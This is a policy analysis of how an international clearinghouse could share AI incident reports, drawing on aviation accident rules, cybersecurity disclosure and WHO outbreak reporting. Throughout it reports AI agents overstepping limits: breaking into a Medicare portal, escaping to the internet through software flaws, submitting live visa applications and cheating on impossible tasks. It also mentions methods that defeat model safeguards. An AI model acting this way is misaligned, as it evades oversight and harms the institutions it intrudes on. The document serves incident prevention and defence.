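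The published totals can reveal individual companies' figures. In the example above, A knows its own 4, so it learns that B and C had 8 escapes between them. If C also tells A its figure, A can work out B's. *Advancing SCRAM*, a 2024 MIT thesis by Magrefty, showed that SCRAM's totals revealed sensitive information about individual firms, and found existing privacy methods inadequate for such small groups. The SCRAM team had hoped to recruit 70 or 80 companies, but there are fewer frontier AI developers than that.

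One of Magrefty's proposals adapts randomised response, an old survey method. Suppose the clearinghouse asks twelve developers whether their agents have escaped. Each tosses a coin in private. On heads it answers truthfully, and on tails it tosses again and lets the second toss decide whether it says yes or no. A "yes" then proves little about any one developer. On average a quarter of the group say yes by chance, so staff can subtract 3 from the number of yeses and double the result to estimate how many had escapes. For the same protection, the estimate is much less accurate in a small group. The typical error is 3 with twelve developers, or 25% of the group, but would be 30 with 1,200, or 2.5%.

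A membership credential of the kind mentioned earlier can use signed serial numbers. Before any incident, each developer creates several random numbers and disguises them mathematically. The clearinghouse checks that the developer is a member and signs the disguised numbers without being able to read them. The developer removes the disguise, which leaves the signatures valid, and later attaches one signed number to a report. Staff can see that a member sent the report, but not which member. Every member has to collect its numbers in advance, because a request made an hour before a report arrives would identify the sender. The text of the report can also give the sender away.

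None of these methods can verify that a report is true. *Reduce to the Max* (2011), which describes a way to add up private figures, assumes that participants may be curious about one another's data but won't enter false data. Honest mistakes also get through. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022) notes that one of the firms in the SCRAM project had formatted its data wrongly. Such errors are harder to catch when nobody is allowed to see the inputs. Somebody therefore still has to reproduce the reported flaw.

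### Hiding the company and hiding the country

According to Epoch AI, American companies developed over half of known large-scale models and Chinese companies a quarter. Suppose twelve developers divide in roughly those proportions, with seven in the United States, three in China and two elsewhere. If readers learn that a report is American, each American company's probability of having written it rises from 1/12 to 1/7, whereas if they learn that it is Chinese, each Chinese company's rises to 1/3. Chinese developers therefore lose more anonymity when readers learn the country, and they also have more to fear from measures against a whole country's industry.

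A report can reveal its source's country even when it hides the company fairly well. If technical details narrow the source to three Chinese developers and one American one, all equally likely, each company has a 25% chance of being the source, but the report is 75% likely to be Chinese. If the details leave only the three Chinese developers, the country is certain. This is the homogeneity attack again, with nationality as the sensitive entry.

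A report's language may also reveal which country it came from. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, trained AI classifiers to identify researchers' native language from English abstracts, choosing among eight languages or varieties. The better classifier was right for 73% of abstracts published up to 2015 and 63% of those from 2023 to 2025, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Most groups became harder to identify over time, but Chinese authors did not. The test used only 50 papers per language in each period. Rewriting text with AI weakened the signal more than the passage of time had, so it is worth rewriting reports this way. Staff would also have to remove mentions of working hours, cloud providers and types of chip, any of which might reveal the country.

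How much staff can hide depends mostly on what the report is about:

| Content | Can staff hide the company? | Can staff hide the country? |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in software that most developers run | Usually | Usually |
| Common failure, such as agents cheating on impossible tasks | Usually, without transcripts | Usually, after rewriting |
| Break-in at another organisation | Rarely, because the victim may know | Rarely |
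| Finding that depends on a training method | Only if several developers use the method | Only if developers in both countries use it |
| New dangerous capability | Almost never | Only if both countries have models at that level |

Admitting smaller developers and independent testers would make the source of reports in the first two rows harder to identify, because these groups could have found the same problems. It would not help conceal the source of a report about a capability that only two laboratories could have reached.

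### Warnings that carry a name

Some warnings may be better with the sender's name on them. Recipients can call the sender and can judge a capability warning by the sender's record. The clearinghouse also saves the time it would have spent hiding the sender's identity, which could matter more than anything else during an attack.

American practice is moving toward disclosure by named companies. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force then said developers must disclose incidents immediately. Anonymity would have been of little use to Anthropic, since the department already had the applications. But Anthropic was dealing with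 its own government, so the case is weak evidence of whether a Chinese company would put its name on a warning to American rivals.

The clearinghouse could let senders choose whether to sign their warnings, but each sender's choice affects the other developers. If five of twelve developers always sign, an unsigned warning must come from one of the other seven. Developers that stay anonymous may also look as if they have more to hide.

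If others can test a flaw, several members could sign the alert together. Staff would ask three members to reproduce the problem, then issue the alert with their names and the sender's in alphabetical order. Recipients would know that four companies had confirmed the flaw but not which one found it first. This would take a day or two, and those three members would see the details before anyone else.

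## Will rival states investigate together? The civil aviation rules

The title of a final report on an aviation accident names the airline, the manufacturer and the model of aircraft, and investigators withhold only the names of the people involved. These rules are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, adopted the first version in 1951. Annex 13 has always applied to governments hostile to each other, so its history gives some idea of whether rivals will investigate a failure together.

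### From the first notice to the final report

The current edition of ICAO's *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024) took effect in November 2024. Governments must meet its standards unless they tell ICAO that their own rules differ, but they need only try to follow its recommended practices.

An accident can involve several states. The state of occurrence is where the accident happened, the state of registry is where the aircraft is registered, and the state of the operator is the airline's home country. The states of design and manufacture are home to the companies that designed and assembled the aircraft.

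The state of occurrence must notify the other states involved "with a minimum of delay", and must also notify ICAO if the aircraft is large or has jet engines. It may not delay the notice because some facts are missing. If it doesn't know about a serious incident on its own territory, the state of registry or of the operator must tell it.

The state of occurrence also leads the investigation, although it can delegate the work. Over the high seas, the state of registry leads. If the state of occurrence neither investigates nor delegates, the other states involved may ask to take over. If it does not answer within 30 days, the state that asked should go ahead with the information it has, but doing so gives it no right to the wreckage.

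Each of the other states may appoint an accredited representative, normally a professional investigator, who can bring advisers from the airline or manufacturer. Representatives may examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses, see all the relevant evidence and join the discussion of causes. In return, they must share what they know and disclose nothing without the lead state's consent. They may still report to their own governments so that the governments can act on a danger.

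The lead state must send the others a preliminary report within 30 days of the accident, and ICAO recommends publishing one when public interest is high. Later it sends them a draft of the final report, and they have 30 days to comment, or 60 if they ask for more time. The lead state must either work their comments into the text or attach them. Hostile governments don't have to agree on a cause, because each can put its objections on record.

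The lead state should publish the final report within twelve months "if possible", so the deadline is a target. A state that misses it must publish a progress statement on every anniversary of the accident.

Investigators must recommend preventive action as soon as they think it necessary, including to authorities abroad, without waiting for any of these reports. A state that receives a recommendation has 90 days to explain what it has done or why it will do nothing. A clearinghouse could copy this. Failures have recurred at nuclear plants after earlier reports described them, and a deadline for replies would at least show which recipients had ignored a warning.

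The only purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, so investigators work separately from any court that assigns blame. The lead state may not release cockpit recordings, witness statements or medical details for other purposes unless an authority it has chosen decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to this and future investigations. Before a court can use such a record, the authority must find that the case depends on a fact that nobody can establish without it. If China led the investigation, an American engineer who gave a statement would therefore depend on a Chinese official's judgement to keep it out of court.

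### China Eastern flight 5735

On 21 March 2022 a China Eastern Airlines Boeing 737-800 dived into a hillside in southern China, killing all 132 people on board. China led the investigation as the state of occurrence, registry and operator. The United States took part as the state of design and manufacture, through its accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). China issued visas to the American team eight days after the crash and sent the flight recorders to the NTSB's laboratory in Washington. By July 2022 the NTSB had reported on the flight data.

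The public learned much less from China:

| Date | What Annex 13 calls for | What China published |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Preliminary report | A summary, on the 30th day |
| March 2023 | Final report if possible, otherwise a statement on progress | A very short statement |
| March 2024 | The same | A statement that found nothing wrong with the aircraft, staff or procedures |
| March 2025 | The same | Nothing |
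| March 2026 | The same | Nothing |

By May 2026 China had still not published a final report. That may not breach a standard, because the twelve-month date is only a target. Omitting the anniversary statements does breach one, unless China has told ICAO that its practice differs from the standard.

Chinese authorities have reportedly given national security as the reason, according to The Straits Times' *Probe into fatal China Eastern plane crash points to a deliberate fuel*. A document that circulated on Chinese social media in 2025, supposedly the regulator's reply to an information request, also mentioned social stability, but journalists could not verify it. AsiaOne's *US report China Eastern jet fuel supply was off ahead of deadly* (2026) reports that the regulator did not answer questions from Reuters in May 2026 and that a foreign ministry spokesperson declined to discuss the American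 findings.

Those findings became public because a Chinese citizen asked the NTSB for them under the American Freedom of Information Act. They show that the fuel switches for both engines moved to the cutoff position at the same moment, while the aircraft was cruising at 29,000 feet. It then dived and rolled all the way over. The control wheel moved back and forth. Jeff Guzzetti, a former American investigator, said this "has the earmarks of a struggle in the cockpit", though he did not think the data conclusive, according to WTOP News' *Both engines shut off and cockpit struggle came before 2022 China plane* (2026).

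The flight data recorder lost power at 26,000 feet, but the cockpit voice recorder had a battery and kept running. The NTSB recovered four segments of the cockpit audio, gave them to China and says it kept no copy. Public knowledge of the crash therefore comes almost entirely from the flight data, which the NTSB did copy.

The American release probably departed from the rules too. Under Annex 13, a state that has flight recorder data may not release it without the lead state's express consent. American law, however, lets the NTSB release records from a foreign investigation two years after the accident, even if the lead state has not finished. Unless China agreed to the release or the United States had told ICAO that its law differs, each country broke a standard.

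Annex 13 offers a more polite route. If the lead state publishes neither a report nor a statement within a reasonable time, a participating state may ask it for permission to publish the safety issues, and should publish them if it gets no reply within 30 days. The lead state can block this by refusing. There appears to be no public sign that the United States tried this route.

The private exchange went better than the publication, and it is more relevant to a clearinghouse, which would publish few of its reports. American investigators had the flight data within four months, and the NTSB says its work found no safety issues, which is some reassurance about other 737s. But airlines elsewhere have learned nothing from whatever China knows about the crew. Many pilots avoid seeking help for mental illness because they fear losing their medical certificates, and a full report might have helped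 airlines deal with that.

### Korean Air Lines flight 007

China let the Americans see the flight data but kept its conclusions from the public, whereas the Soviet Union hid the evidence itself. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean Air Lines Boeing 747 that had strayed over Soviet territory on its way from Anchorage to Seoul. All 269 people on board died. Moscow claimed the aircraft had been spying.

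Soviet divers recovered the flight recorders that autumn, but the government denied having them and its ships kept pretending to search. According to documents that Russia released in 1992, the defence minister and the head of the KGB had advised the Soviet leader to keep the recorders secret because Western governments could use the data to support their account as easily as Moscow could to support its own.

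ICAO does not normally take part in investigations unless the responsible state asks, according to its *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13 of the Chicago*. After this crash, its governing council ordered its own inquiry. The investigators did not have the recorders, so they had to simulate routes the aircraft might have taken. They found no sign that the crew knew they were off course, but could not establish how the aircraft had strayed.

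Russia gave ICAO the tapes in January 1993, and the reopened inquiry reported that summer. It found that the autopilot had held a constant magnetic heading instead of following the navigation system, and that the crew had not noticed for more than five hours. Other airlines would have wanted to understand this kind of mistake in 1983.

The collapse of the Soviet Union led to the release of the tapes, which ICAO's rules had failed to secure for nine years. ICAO was still useful then, because Russia could hand the tapes to a body that was neither American nor Korean. Ordinary investigations under Annex 13 have little need for an intermediary, because governments send each other the evidence directly. This is closer to what Godek and Elmgren propose for AI than to a clearinghouse.

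The Soviet government was also hiding something its own forces had done. A government would probably behave similarly if its intelligence service had been running an AI agent that got out of control. The China Eastern case is a better comparison for an accident at a private company.

### Who would investigate the Medicare breach?

If a treaty like Annex 13 had covered AI in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare statistics portal, it would have assigned the roles roughly as follows.

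| Role | Country | Rights and duties |
|---|---|---|
| State of occurrence | Australia, whose portal the agent entered | Leads, and can demand all relevant information from other states |
| State of the operator | United States, because OpenAI ran the agent | Must notify Australia if Australia does not know; can demand a place in the investigation |
| State of design and manufacture | United States, because OpenAI built the model | Can send a representative, with OpenAI engineers as advisers, and comment on the draft report |
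| Hosting state | Wherever the computers that ran the agent stood | Must supply relevant information; can send a representative if it helps on request |
| State of registry | None | In aviation, leads when the location is unclear |

Annex 13 has no category for a hosting state, but it places a similar duty on a state whose facilities or services an aircraft used before an accident. A country that had only rented out a data centre would know little about the agent, though it might be able to preserve the machines' records.

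The notification rule fits the case well. Australia did not know about the breach, so Washington would have had to report it at once, even without the full facts. That would have ruled out OpenAI's four-week wait for more information. But Annex 13 binds only governments, so a domestic law would also have to require OpenAI to tell Washington.

The 30-day deadline is poorly suited to AI incidents because it runs from the date of the accident. People usually notice a plane crash, but this deadline would have expired in July, before anyone had noticed the breach. An AI rule would have to run from discovery instead. Because that would reward companies for not looking, the rule would also have to require them to search old test and training runs.

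The location of an AI incident can also be hard to establish. An AI agent's commands may run in one country, break into a server in a second and expose the records of people in a third. When nobody can establish where an air accident happened, the state where the aircraft is registered leads the investigation. AI models have no equivalent nationality. A treaty could give the lead to the country of the organisation that suffered the break-in, but it would need a tiebreaker for incidents with victims in several countries.

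The roles would separate further with open models, which anyone can download. If an American company ran a Z.ai model that broke into a Canadian hospital's computers, Canada would lead the investigation, the United States would be the state of the operator, and China would be the state of design. Z.ai would have no logs of the break-in, because the model ran on someone else's machines. As an adviser to the Chinese representative, Z.ai could learn what its model had done and warn other users.

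### Evidence that stays with the developer

After a crash on land, the state where the wreckage lies leads the investigation. It has wreckage that the manufacturer's country wants to see, and the manufacturer's country has the expertise to interpret it, so each has a reason to cooperate. China Eastern's recorders went to Washington partly because American investigators are very good at reading damaged recorders.

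Unlike a plane crash, an AI incident leaves no wreckage. Australia had records of visits to its portal, while OpenAI had the agent's instructions, messages and training history. Under the aviation rules, Australia would have led the investigation, but most of the evidence was in California. If an American agent broke into a Chinese ministry, Beijing would lead and would have to ask Washington for an American company's internal records, which Washington seems very unlikely to send.

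Engineers build flight recorders to survive a crash, and an airline cannot secretly rewrite one that investigators have recovered. A developer writes and stores its own logs, and may delete old ones to save space before anyone knows that they matter. As a partial remedy, the developer could run its logs through a hash function each day, a formula that turns any file into a short fingerprint, and deposit the fingerprint with the clearinghouse. If someone later changed a single character, the fingerprint would no longer match. The clearinghouse would learn nothing about the contents, but it also could not tell whether the developer had left something out before taking the fingerprint.

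Logs have the advantage of being easier to copy than wreckage. The Soviet Union could suppress the evidence for years because it had the only recorders. If investigators in two countries held identical logs from the first week, neither government could suppress the evidence that way. The objection is that each extra copy gives spies another target.

Developers would also resist making copies because an agent's complete logs could reveal a good deal about how they train models. Under Annex 13, representatives get full access to relevant evidence. Boeing can tolerate this, even though China now builds a competitor to the 737, because nobody could learn to build an aircraft from a record of switch positions. Annex 13's list of protected records doesn't include trade secrets, although states may add to the list. An AI version would have to include them. It could also leave the most sensitive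 material to independent reviewers, as with peer reviews.

The largest difference is that no such treaty exists for AI. Without one, every right in the table above is only a request that the other side may refuse. Australia got its answers because OpenAI chose to send an email and later to appear before a parliamentary inquiry.

### Duties without penalties

A treaty would not guarantee a joint investigation either. Governments can opt out of almost everything in Annex 13 by notifying ICAO of differences. They cannot opt out of three duties in the Chicago Convention itself. When an accident to a foreign aircraft causes death or serious injury, the state where it happened must hold an inquiry, let the state of registry send observers and give that state the findings. These duties gave the United States no rights after the China Eastern crash, because the aircraft was Chinese. Even the Council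 of the EU (2026), which supports the latest amendment, provides for notifying ICAO of differences.

That amendment followed investigations that had ended early or passed to other organisations, some without producing a report. ICAO adopted it on 27 March 2026, six days after the fourth anniversary of the China Eastern crash, but the amendment names no country. Under new guidance, a government with a conflict of interest could delegate the investigation, invite ICAO or other states to observe, or publish verified facts promptly. The amendment, which applies from November 2028, also clarifies that investigators must have unrestricted access to evidence. The measures on conflicts of interest are optional, so a government is less likely to use them if it has more to hide.

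Both crashes are notorious because cooperation failed, so they don't show how often it fails, but they do suggest when. China met its obligations while it needed American expertise and had no awkward conclusion to publish. The Soviet Union refused from the start because the evidence threatened its account of events. Under an AI agreement without penalties, governments would probably cooperate just as unevenly, sharing information about flaws in software they both use but stalling over break-ins that embarrassed them.

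Its drafters could still borrow the parts of Annex 13 that do not depend on punishment, such as early notice with incomplete facts and the rule that lets others publish after 30 days of silence. Fixed deadlines are also useful, because they allowed journalists to report in March 2025 and again in March 2026 that China's statement was overdue. No rule set a deadline for OpenAI to tell Australia, so nobody could report that the company had missed one.

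## Will warnings be used for attack? Cybersecurity exchange

An engineer who wants to repair a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an attacker into a system, needs much the same details as the attacker. This makes cybersecurity reports riskier to share than plane crash reports, which are of little use to someone who wants to cause another crash. Some AI reports carry the same risk. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through flaws in a package service, and a full account of those flaws would have been dangerous until the service's maker had repaired them.

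### How response teams exchange warnings

Suppose a CERT in Germany finds that criminals are attacking hospitals from computers in Brazil. It has no authority there, so it sends the computers' addresses to the Brazilian CERT, which can ask the network's owner to disconnect them. The Brazilian team may send back a copy of the malicious program, which the German team can use to protect other hospitals.

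This works only if each team knows whom to contact and trusts them. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) brings such teams together. Fierce Network reports that it started in 1990 in response to a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Its members include governments, companies and researchers, and TechNode (2019) lists Google, Apple, Cisco and Alibaba among them. Members mostly deal with each other directly and know who sent a warning, so FIRST is more of a meeting place than a clearinghouse.

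A recipient also has to know how widely it may share a message, so under the Traffic Light Protocol the sender marks each message with a label. A British government centre created the protocol in 1999, and FIRST took over standardising it in 2015, according to Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates*. The current version has four labels (FIRST, 2022).

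| Label | Who may see the message |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who received it |
| Amber | People who need to know in the recipient's organisation and among its clients; the sender can exclude the clients |
| Green | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* requires recipients to get the sender's explicit permission before sharing information more widely than its label allows. In a clearinghouse that hides the sender, staff would have to relay these requests and the replies. The labels also depend on good faith. HKCERT's *New Traffic Light Protocol standard released after five years* notes that FIRST does not intend them to affect freedom-of-information laws, and a label would not excuse a company from a law that required it to inform a ministry.

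### What Washington and Beijing agreed to exchange

In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies. They also promised to respond promptly to each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity, according to Rennack and Theohary's *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*. China Daily's *China, US take aim at cybercrime* (2016) reported that the two governments were to hold a high-level dialogue on cybercrime twice a year, and that officials could use a hotline when problems arose with a request.

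The dialogue met three times in just over a year. By the second meeting, the two sides had held a joint exercise and agreed on how the hotline would work, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Second U.S.-China Cybercrime and Related Issues High Level Joint Dialogue* (2016). At the third, in December 2016, they welcomed the hotline's launch and proposed to regularly exchange malicious programs and the addresses of attacking computers, and to tell each other how useful the information had been. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016) also records plans for a meeting with technology companies and a fourth round in 2017.

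The Trump administration replaced the dialogue with a broader one on law enforcement and cybersecurity, which met in October 2017 and does not appear to have met again. There appears to be no public count of what the two sides exchanged, and no detailed account of direct cooperation between their national CERTs. China's team, CNCERT/CC, has agreements with 31 foreign teams, but the list is not public.

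The choice of material is still informative. Malware that criminals have already used is evidence of a past attack, and sharing it mostly helps defenders. Neither of the 2016 summaries mentions sharing unfixed vulnerabilities, which intelligence agencies want for themselves.

### Holding a flaw until its maker repairs it

Under coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a vulnerability tells the product's maker privately. The two agree on a publication date and keep the details secret until then, which is called an embargo. The maker prepares a fix, and they publish it together with the warning. If the finder doesn't know whom to contact, or several makers' products have the same flaw, a third party can check the report, find the makers and settle the date.

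Japan has used a third party to handle vulnerability reports since 2004. The Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a government agency, receives the reports, and a response team, JPCERT/CC, coordinates with the makers, according to IPA's *情報セキュリティ早期警戒パートナーシップガイドライン* (2022). The scheme had received 19,859 reports by the end of 2025, or about 77 a month (IPA, 2026). So an intermediary can handle dangerous information about companies' products for two decades, at least when everyone involved answers to one government.

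Each additional recipient makes an embargo more likely to fail. If each recipient independently has a 2% chance of leaking the details before the repair is ready, the chance of at least one leak is 2% with one recipient, 22% with twelve and 45% with thirty.

### Log4j

A repair can also reveal the flaw it fixes. Log4j is free software that developers have built into thousands of programs to record what happens inside them. On 24 November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, part of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, privately reported a flaw in Log4j to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that supports the software. The flaw let attackers take control of other people's machines.

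Apache judged an embargo impractical because so many organisations used the software, and its volunteers worked on the fix in public view. On 9 December a Chinese security company posted a partly redacted demonstration of the flaw. Apache released the fix the next day, ahead of schedule. Five days after the post, one internet company was seeing 400 attempted attacks a second. In its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel set up by the American government, judged it reasonable to suppose that someone had worked out the flaw from the draft fix, but could not verify this.

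The board also searched classified and commercial records for earlier attacks. It found only activity from 1 December that looked like someone testing the engineer's demonstration, and nothing that pointed to the Chinese government. These findings are weak evidence of how Beijing treats early reports, because according to the government, Alibaba didn't notify the industry ministry until 13 December, when the flaw was already public.

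### China's two-day rule

Alibaba's silence mattered because a new Chinese rule on vulnerabilities had taken effect that September. Duan and Xie (2021), in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, explain that companies must report vulnerabilities in their own products to the industry ministry within two days, but are only encouraged to report those in other people's products. People who look for vulnerabilities may not send unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's maker. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, still list the rule among China's main cybersecurity regulations.

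On this reading, Alibaba did nothing wrong, because Log4j was Apache's product. But the ministry suspended an information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not reported the flaw promptly, according to Chinese press reports cited in ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*. The Cyber Safety Review Board could not find an official explanation, and the ministry did not answer its question about a penalty. The South China Morning Post reported that Alibaba Cloud promised to improve its compliance.

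Losing a partnership for six months is a light penalty, but other Chinese companies could see that "encouraged" meant something close to "required". The board worried that researchers would no longer warn foreign makers first.

The ban on sending details abroad is a more direct obstacle for a clearinghouse. If the developer in Beijing found a flaw in someone else's package software, it could tell the maker, but probably could not tell a clearinghouse in another country until the flaw was public. It is less clear whether the rule also covers an AI model's misbehaviour, since it was written for ordinary hardware and software.

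### From the ministry to the security agencies

In *Sleight of hand*, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) traced where reports go after a company files them. The industry ministry must share them with the police ministry and CNCERT/CC. CNCERT/CC runs its own database and gives outside partners access to it. Those partners include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, which is China's main civilian intelligence agency, and a military contractor that Cary and Del Rosso link to the hacking of the American insurer Anthem.

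This shows that Chinese intelligence officers can read the reports, but not that they have used any particular one in an attack. Other evidence suggests they use vulnerabilities from similar sources. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found that a database run by the Ministry of State Security published severe vulnerabilities late, probably so that hackers could use them first. Leaked chats from the Chinese contractor i-Soon, described by Insurance Journal (2025), include a discussion of asking the police ministry for flaws researchers had found at a hacking contest. But neither case involves reports made under the 2021 rule, since the database predated it and relied on voluntary reports, and the chats concern a contest.

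Microsoft said in 2022 that the two-day rule had "likely" contributed to a rise in Chinese state hackers' use of previously unknown flaws. Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. There is strong evidence that Chinese agencies collect vulnerabilities from civilian researchers, but weaker evidence that the rule has caused more attacks.

The rule may also have left some makers less well informed. CNCERT/CC's public database listed a few hundred vulnerabilities in industrial control systems each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso infer that the ministry was not passing reports on to the makers, since the database would have published them once a repair came out. One foreign company told them that it reported flaws in its products to the ministry but received no reports of those that others had found. This account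 comes from a single anonymous company, but American members would soon leave a clearinghouse that worked this way.

American policy has also reduced reporting. Cary and Del Rosso cite the Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) as evidence that Chinese firms reported significantly fewer vulnerabilities after the United States put them on a trade blacklist.

### What American agencies keep

The American government also keeps some vulnerabilities secret so that it can use them. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, officials decide case by case whether to tell the product's maker about a flaw. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* describes the process as generally favouring disclosure, but officials would have no reason to weigh a flaw's intelligence value if they never kept any secret.

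Vulnerabilities that governments keep secret can leak. The best-known case came in 2017, when someone published hacking tools stolen from the National Security Agency. Hackers whom the American and British governments later linked to North Korea used one in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had released a fix two months before the attack, but many organisations had not installed it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, criticised governments for stockpiling vulnerabilities.

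Cary and Del Rosso stress that American reporting, unlike Chinese reporting, is voluntary, so the agencies must find or buy vulnerabilities, or persuade someone to hand them over. A Chinese developer would still have reason to worry about a clearinghouse with American members. Any of them could choose to pass a warning to the US government, and the developer would probably never find out.

### Microsoft, Huawei and selective sharing

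Microsoft gives security companies around the world early details of flaws in its products so that they can protect customers. In July 2025, after a wave of attacks through its SharePoint software, it investigated whether one of these companies had leaked such details. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reported that Microsoft then restricted access for companies in countries that require them to report vulnerabilities to the government. These companies now get a general written description of a flaw instead of code that demonstrates it, according to Paganini's *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (2025).

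Neither account establishes that a Chinese company leaked anything. Microsoft acted on the suspicion, and the boards of American AI developers would probably do the same. Microsoft's criterion is useful because it depends on what a country's law requires, not which country it is. If the United States introduced a similar duty, the same restriction would apply to American companies.

FIRST had less choice when it suspended the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei in September 2019, after changes to American export controls. The Council on Foreign Relations (2019) explained that it was unclear whether sharing information among members counted as a restricted export of technology. FIRST said it regretted the decision and would work with Huawei and the American Commerce Department to resolve the problem. Legal uncertainty in one country was enough for an international body to suspend Huawei,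 without anyone having to show that the company had misused a warning. Huawei's customers lost some protection as a result.

### Which AI reports could help an attacker

A flaw in software that multiple AI developers use is an ordinary vulnerability, and coordinated disclosure suits it well. A finding that agents cheat on impossible tasks is closer to a general lesson. Criminals can't use it to break into anything, and developers can act on it without waiting for a fix. The main argument against sharing it is that it might help a rival build better models.

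Reports of methods that get a model to ignore its safeguards are harder to classify. Such a method resembles a vulnerability, but there may be no complete repair. A developer can correct a model that runs on its own computers, but not the copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. It might therefore never be safe to lift an embargo on such a method.

Members can learn from an account of how agents escaped, but someone could also use it to mount an attack. Staff can send members the general lesson at once and describe the particular flaws only after the maker has repaired them.

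When a warning is about what a model can do, there is no product maker to contact for a fix. Delay helps only if defenders use the time to prepare, as Anthropic intended when it gave selected companies early access to Mythos. The warning should list which systems to strengthen and leave out how anyone got the model to attack them.

| Report | What an attacker gains | Who should receive it |
|---|---|---|
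| Unrepaired flaw in shared software | A way in until users install the repair | The maker at once, and all members when the repair is ready |
| Method that defeats safeguards | A method that may keep working on downloaded models | Only developers whose models it works on |
| Account of an escape | A route, if it is still open | All members get the lesson at once and the route after the repair |
| Finding about agents' behaviour | Little | All members at once |
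| New dangerous capability | An idea of what to attempt | Defenders of the systems at risk, then all members, without the method |

### Rules for the dangerous reports

Staff should assume that any government can read what its country's developers receive. If the clearinghouse warned a Chinese developer about a flaw in package software that was part of the developer's own product, the developer would probably have to report it to the ministry within two days, however the clearinghouse had labeled the message. Cary and Del Rosso cite an average of nine days from report to repair for vulnerabilities in 2018 and 2019. At that pace, if the clearinghouse warned members on the first day, the ministry could have the details for about a week before the repair came out.

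Telling only the maker at first makes a warning less likely to be used for attack, but it leaves members exposed in the meantime. Staff can reduce the exposure by sending everyone a precaution that doesn't explain the flaw, such as disconnecting a service for a few days. They should also give the maker a deadline, so that a slow company can't keep the others waiting indefinitely.

The embargo should end early if attackers are already using the flaw, because secrecy then mostly hurts defenders. Many of the people the Cyber Safety Review Board interviewed first heard about Log4j on social media, and a clearinghouse that took two days to approve a notice would not have helped them.

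A neutral clearinghouse would find it hard to adopt Microsoft's method of giving some countries less detail. If Chinese members received less detailed warnings than American members, they would have little reason to report their own failures. The clearinghouse could send the less detailed warnings to everyone, but American developers might then get better warnings from each other and stop relying on it.

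Describing a flaw only vaguely also protects less than it did in 2025, because models such as Mythos are good at finding weaknesses in software, and a recipient with such a model may need only a hint about where to look. For the most serious flaws, until a repair exists, the safest notice may therefore name a precaution without explaining why it is needed. Developers would follow such a notice only if they already trusted the staff who sent it.

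## Will governments allow early warning? Disease outbreaks

A government can stop its companies from sending warnings abroad, or punish those that do. Disease control shows how governments behave when giving an early warning is expensive. A country that reports an outbreak can lose tourists and export orders within days, while much of the benefit goes to its neighbours. The World Health Organization (WHO), a United Nations agency, collects such warnings from countries that are often rivals.

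### How a country reports an outbreak

The International Health Regulations are the binding rules on reporting. They have 196 parties, according to WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025). When a clinic or laboratory finds something worrying, national officials ask four questions about it:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
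3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify WHO. It must also report even a single case of a few diseases, including smallpox and SARS. Because of the fourth question, the prospect of losing trade counts as a reason to report.

Under the amended text published by the Council of the EU, the country must notify within 24 hours of when officials have assessed the event, rather than when the first patient falls ill. Countries should be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours under the regulations, but a government that takes longer also delays its duty to notify.

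WHO may use news reports, emails from doctors or information from other countries without waiting for the government to report an outbreak. It can keep a source's name secret when there is good reason. It then asks the government to verify the report, and the government should send a first reply and whatever information it has within 24 hours. WHO also offers to help assess the danger. If the government declines, WHO may tell other countries what it knows when the danger is great enough. It cannot send in investigators uninvited or fine anyone.

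The system worked in a recent outbreak. On 2 May 2026 Britain notified WHO of severe respiratory illness on a Dutch-flagged cruise ship, according to The Katy News' *Hantavirus cluster linked to cruise ship travel, Multi-country* (2026). The cause was a hantavirus that can spread between people. Health authorities traced passengers who had already left the ship on Saint Helena and elsewhere. By early July there had been 13 cases and three deaths, and WHO declared the outbreak contained in *Hantavirus outbreak linked to cruise ship travel, Multi-locations* (2026). But Britain had little to lose by reporting illness on a foreign ship that had sailed from Argentina.

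The four questions would adapt well to AI. Staff could ask whether the harm was serious, whether the event was unusual, whether it could happen to other developers and whether governments might respond with restrictions. When OpenAI's agents reached the internet in late May, they had done no serious harm, but the event was unusual and other developers ran similar software. Those two yes answers would have been enough, so this test would catch near misses that Karson and Koh's threshold leaves out.

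### What changed in September 2025

*The United States Endorses Amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2024) says that the United States and forty other countries first proposed revising the regulations after COVID-19. WHO's members adopted the amendments on 1 June 2024, and they took effect on 19 September 2025.

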